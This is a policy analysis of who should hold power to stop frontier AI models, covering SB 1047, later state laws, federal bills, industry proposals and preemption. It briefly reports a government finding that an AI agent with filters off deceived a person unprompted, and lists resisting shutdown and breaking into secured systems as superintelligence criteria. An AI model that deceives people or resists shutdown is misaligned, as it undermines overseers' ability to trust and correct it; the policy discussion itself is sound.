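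In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades made in London, even though its regulator had 65 examiners at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to the regulator, and that the regulator had overlooked warning signs in the information it did have. On-site staff would help an AI regulator, but they would still need accurate records and the confidence to challenge the company's explanations.

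The American bank and nuclear regulators raise most of their budgets from fees on the companies they oversee, so they can expand without competing for taxpayers' money. California's proposed surcharge would partly apply this approach to AI, but the money would fund public computing rather than inspectors.

### What voluntary access has taught governments

So far the public has learned more about frontier models from voluntary government testing than from compulsory powers. UK AISI has shown, for instance, that an agent with its filters off may deceive a real person without being instructed to. The public has learned nothing comparable from the requests under Article 91 or the reports under SB 53.

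The comparison makes voluntary access look somewhat better than it is, because UK AISI started testing models long before the Commission could demand anything, and the results of compulsory requests are mostly confidential. CAISI's results are often confidential too, so the agencies may know much more than they have published.

When access is voluntary, developers also set its terms. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before August, while the AI Office still had no power to require it. The offer gave Europe some early knowledge of a model that worried its politicians, but Anthropic chose which agency received access. METR depends on developers too, for access and computing credits. One of its staff told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters.

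The British institute's advantage seems to come mostly from its early start, its budget and the staff it could hire. The Commission could copy the budget and the hiring without giving up any of its legal powers.

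## Why disputes over AI oversight turn on government powers

As introduced by Senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, SB 1047 would have given California its own regulator for frontier AI. Developers would have had to certify to a new Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, that they had met the bill's safety requirements. The division would have reviewed the certifications, issued guidance and charged fees to cover its costs.

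The bill would also have let the state act before anyone was hurt. The attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of a model's development cost for a first violation, even if it caused no harm. If there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a judge could have ordered the developer to delete the model and its weights.

### How SB 1047 changed before the veto

Anthropic objected to both features in a letter to Wiener in July 2024. It argued that safety practices were still developing and that a new agency might impose the wrong ones. The company wanted developers to write their own safety plans and face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill in August, arguing that frontier models were a matter for Congress.

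Wiener accepted much of Anthropic's case. His August amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges, and limited the main fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence cases, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. A nine-member board within an existing agency would have approved updates to the bill's thresholds and audit rules. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

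Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he focused on which models the bill covered and wrote little about the state's powers. The bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. He warned that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill set the same strict standards for a large model whether people used it for critical decisions or basic tasks.

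Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that consequences for bad actors should be enforceable, so it is hard to read his veto as a rejection of government power in general. But the bill no longer included the proposed regulator when it reached him, so his message does not show whether he would have accepted that regulator.

### What the later state laws kept

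California, New York and Illinois kept SB 1047's written safety plans and incident reports but dropped most of the provisions that could have kept a model off the market.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | No | No; legislators passed one in June 2025, but the final law dropped it | No |
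| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes, from 2026 | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $50 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under any of the three laws.

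CSIS concludes from its comparison that the most burdensome state proposals failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. But the sample is small. The main failure was SB 1047, and the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still pending when the comparison ended in June 2026. Clauses that legislators removed from bills that passed are better evidence. The first version of the RAISE Act required developers to hire an outside evaluator, but legislators removed this duty after fierce opposition. California legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

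Illinois is an exception because it enacted an audit duty that goes beyond what most developers were doing. The duty gives officials no new way to stop a model.

### Who judges the risk

One explanation for this pattern is that a government power changes who judges whether a model is too dangerous. A developer that must publish a safety plan still makes that judgment itself, but if an official can block the model, the developer may lose a product it considers safe. An engineering mandate usually requires less of developers. For example, a developer that hosts its own model can already cancel accounts and stop servers, so a shutdown requirement mainly obliges it to maintain and test those controls.

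The dispute over evaluators fits this explanation. Outside evaluators can contradict the developer's conclusion that a model is safe, even though they cannot switch anything off.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, fits this pattern even better. The company was willing to accept a good deal of regulation. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo regular outside evaluation. But the company proposed much tighter limits on who could stop a model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for a suspension, even if it had found an imminent risk. No other federal agency could act on its own.

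The danger would also have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, and threaten more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that a model likely to kill only a few people would fall below that threshold.

The explanation works less well for the White House, which objected to a Utah bill even though the bill's main duties left developers to judge their own models. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, HB 286, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia. The bill would have required public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).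 A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

#### The fight over SB 1047's shutdown clause

Supporters of open weights also fought an engineering mandate, SB 1047's "kill switch". In *Fortune* in August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that it would discourage programmers from building on open models, because they would fear losing the software their work depended on.

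Wiener had already answered part of this objection by limiting the shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled. Meta, for example, would not have had to turn off copies of a model that other people had downloaded. But the bill had a related problem for open developers, because a covered model that someone fine-tuned for less than $10 million still counted as a derivative of the original. The original developer therefore had to consider what strangers might do with its weights, which it could not recall if something went wrong.

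Engineering mandates are easier to accept only when they match how a developer already works. A shutdown requirement mostly formalises what a company selling access through an API can already do, but a broad version could make it unlawful for a company to publish model weights. CSIS calls the shutdown clause one of the bill's most controversial, though it gave officials no power to order a shutdown themselves.

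### Who would decide under the current proposals

Members of Congress would give the power to stop an AI model to different officials. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would give it to the Secretary of Commerce, while Ted Lieu would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Obernolte says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" while protecting the public from catastrophe.

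Two other Democrats put more weight on technical standards. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for organisations that use AI agents, including several layers of security in case one fails. Senator Mark Warner, who wrote the Secure AI Act, has also proposed a SAFE AI Act, under which NIST would lead a process to test and verify models. The bill would also prohibit software designed to bypass AI safety controls.

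Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to decide in advance. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency is in place to protect the public. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Sanders said that "when you are racing towards a cliff", "you hit the brakes" rather than ease off the accelerator.

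Someone must still decide which models a ban covers. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a person tries to shut the model down. Some existing models have already broken into secured systems. Which models the ban covered would depend largely on how many criteria a model had to meet and who tested it.

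Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that congressional Republicans have mostly followed him. His administration prefers voluntary testing and the White House accord, although it used export controls when it wanted to restrict two Anthropic models.

#### Two essays from 30 November

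The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published proposals on the same day. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, the pace of frontier development, and limits on AI that improves itself. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

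The proposals by Anthropic's CEO would give the government considerably more power than the company's October draft. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants authorities to be able to follow a clear procedure to block a model's release, training or internal use if it poses an unacceptable risk. They could also stop a model that reached a set level of ability without the safety and security measures required at that level.

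Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model before using it to improve the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI told TechCrunch the proposed waits were too short and would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

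They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would score lower. The measure is precise, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers it hard to compare between laboratories, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

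The essay does not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored a threshold. It leaves "society" to decide how far AI should surpass people and gives the government no particular role. OpenAI had been more specific in September, when it called for mandatory national safety requirements. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supported the FRONTIER Act's independent assessments but had not endorsed the whole bill.

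| Proposal | Who decides whether a model must stop | Grounds for stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident |
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | The developer | None set; the NSA offers guidance |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Congress, through a general ban | The model meets the definition of superintelligence |
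| Anthropic's October draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of a catastrophe from one of three causes |
| Amodei's November principles | A public authority | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |
| Altman and Brockman's essay | Not specified | Passing a capability threshold without adequate safeguards |

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI doubts that Anthropic will lobby for what Amodei describes in his essay. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Bullock had called the company's draft "pretty reasonable" in October, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He was much harsher after the essay, noting that the draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it contained none of the essay's stronger ideas. He suggested that an easy test would be to write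 the bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic whether it supports it.

### Expertise and commercial pressure

The strongest argument for leaving decisions to developers is that they know their models best and can act without first proving that action is justified. Anthropic, for example, has delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

The delay also shows how caution can reduce a company's lead over its rivals. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, six weeks uses up about half its lead. Altman and Brockman make a similar complaint about their own pause in September. They say it put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage while the company could not tell whether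 its rivals were following comparable standards.

The argument may be right even though both companies have an interest in rules that also slow their competitors. A rule that binds every large developer reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful. It needs an enforcer, because a company gains most from breaking a shared promise when everyone else keeps it. Amodei accepts that this applies to his own industry, and writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

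### Whether officials can make the judgment

Anthropic objected to the Frontier Model Division in 2024 partly over competence, since a new agency would have been writing rules for a technology whose own developers were still working out good practice. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei raises another concern, that AI can change completely in the years Congress takes to pass a law.

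Slow legislation can also be a reason to give an agency more power. If Congress writes a computing threshold into a statute, it may have to pass another statute to change the number, whereas an agency can update it by regulation. The final SB 1047 allowed such updates, which partly answers Newsom's concern that the rules might not keep up.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, want stricter limits. In an essay that Common Dreams summarises, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerous work with official backing.

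If they are right, developers cannot make the judgment reliably either, so the important question is who has to prove the case. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power requires the Secretary to show that a model is dangerous, so uncertainty usually favours the developer. Under Altman and Brockman's thresholds, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, and uncertainty would delay the model. Officials need much less expertise to find a company's evidence incomplete than to prove that its model could cause a disaster.

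### Licensing and competition

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argues that requiring approval before release would create a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving licence offices known for long queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him predicting long delays, a Chinese victory in AI and "pure regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors.

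If an agency is small, models could wait in a queue to be tested. Suppose it can test two models at a time and each test takes a month. It could finish 24 tests a year, so if developers submitted 36 models in the first year, 12 would still be waiting at the end of it. The wait would hurt a company with one product more than a company with ten.

But this objection applies mainly to systems that make developers wait for approval, and neither the Secure AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act would create one. CSIS notes that OpenAI supported licensing powerful models in 2023, which is some evidence for Sacks's suspicion that large companies can tolerate licensing.

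Limiting the rules to large developers reduces the burden on newcomers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defends the FRONTIER Act by arguing that not every developer needs the same regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that only incumbents can afford the lawyers needed to influence such rules. A small company pays nothing while it stays below the threshold, but a fast-growing challenger would face the full cost just as it began to compete with the leaders. Legislators could phase in the duties over a year or two, though a dangerous model from a newcomer would need attention sooner.

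### Political misuse and civil liberties

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but doesn't discuss how to control the officials who would hold the kill switch. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made political misuse of such a switch easier to imagine, because it followed a public dispute between the administration and Anthropic.

That episode also supports the opposite conclusion, since the administration acted without an AI safety law. A new statute with a clear trigger, written reasons and a quick appeal could restrain officials, provided it also limited their use of older laws. Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic's draft would, adds more protection. Approval need not take weeks, because under the ordinary federal rules a judge can issue a temporary restraining order lasting up to 14 days without first hearing the other side. The judge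 would still have to assess a highly technical claim quickly.

Democrats have a particular reason to care about these safeguards. Trump remains president until January 2029, so if Congress passed Lieu's bill in 2027, his appointees would be the first to use it.

Civil-liberties groups do not consistently take either side. In the 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who argued that export controls on encryption code violated his right to free speech. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court later withdrew the ruling, and the government relaxed its controls. Advocates of open models now make a similar argument about model weights. An order against publishing weights would affect researchers and hobbyists as well as the developer. In 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology joined Mozilla in urging the Commerce Department to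 protect openness in AI.

The same group also wants the government to intervene against companies. Its AI governance specialist Miranda Bogen told Mother Jones that developers were unlikely to fix serious problems without interventions that changed their incentives. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the 2025 attempt to suspend state AI laws, many of which deal with discrimination and surveillance. A group can consistently favour audits and reporting while opposing a broad power to stop people publishing code.

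### Auditors as a substitute for officials

Private evaluators seem to offer a compromise because they bring outside expertise while giving the government less power. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports audits but doubts that they will have much effect. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that a determined company could satisfy any risk-report requirement on paper. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another for actual use.

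A company may have an innocent reason for keeping two documents, since it may not want every internal commitment to become legally enforceable. His criticism of embedded evaluators is harder to answer. He reports that developers have let evaluators in without giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. A company that can limit what its evaluators see still has considerable control over the result.

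Evaluators and officials can also do different jobs. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would look for the danger and the Secretary would decide whether to issue an order. An audit requirement alone offers little protection against a company that ignores a bad report.

### Whether federal law should override state law

Preemption raises the same dispute between levels of government, because it determines whether states can act when Congress or the president will not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

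The industry's case is mainly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow companies down. Most of those 131 laws have little to do with frontier models.

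Opposition crosses party lines. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter in June opposing the three-year freeze on state laws proposed in an early version of the FRONTIER Act. The signers feared that technology companies would use the freeze to get other state protections struck down in court.

Some proposals would strengthen federal power over AI developers while weakening state power. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The company had said in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so its draft is consistent with that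 position only if it counts as a strong law.

Trahan and Lieu now want federal law to set a floor that states may exceed, rather than a ceiling. Lieu would reject a bill that set a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast. In his November essay, Amodei also favours a floor in most areas, and he would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the regulations.

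A federal floor is simple to apply when two rules differ only in strictness. If federal law required incident reports within 72 hours, that deadline would override California's 15-day one, but a state could still require reports within 24 hours. Whole systems are harder to compare. The Illinois audit covers some companies with high revenue and modest AI spending that the federal FRONTIER Act would exempt, while the Act would cover others that Illinois leaves out. A court could not easily decide which is more protective, so Congress would need to specify whether to compare the laws clause by clause.

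### The new Congress

Voters gave Democrats a majority of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Because the question combined AI with data centres, many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, and the poll does not measure how many wanted the government to be able to shut down a model.

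The majorities are large enough to pass a bill through the House but not to make it law over Trump's objection. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

Some Republicans are already involved. Moran, Lieu's partner on the AI Kill Switch Act, will lead a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats. The caucus has more than two dozen members and plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction. A bipartisan FRONTIER Act still depends on Obernolte, who has not agreed to Trahan's changes. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

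States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Unless Congress preempts them, those states could pass reporting laws like California's or try again to enact the powers that legislators removed from SB 1047. Wiener won a seat in the House, and his federal agenda includes independently verified safety standards and fines for companies that violate them.
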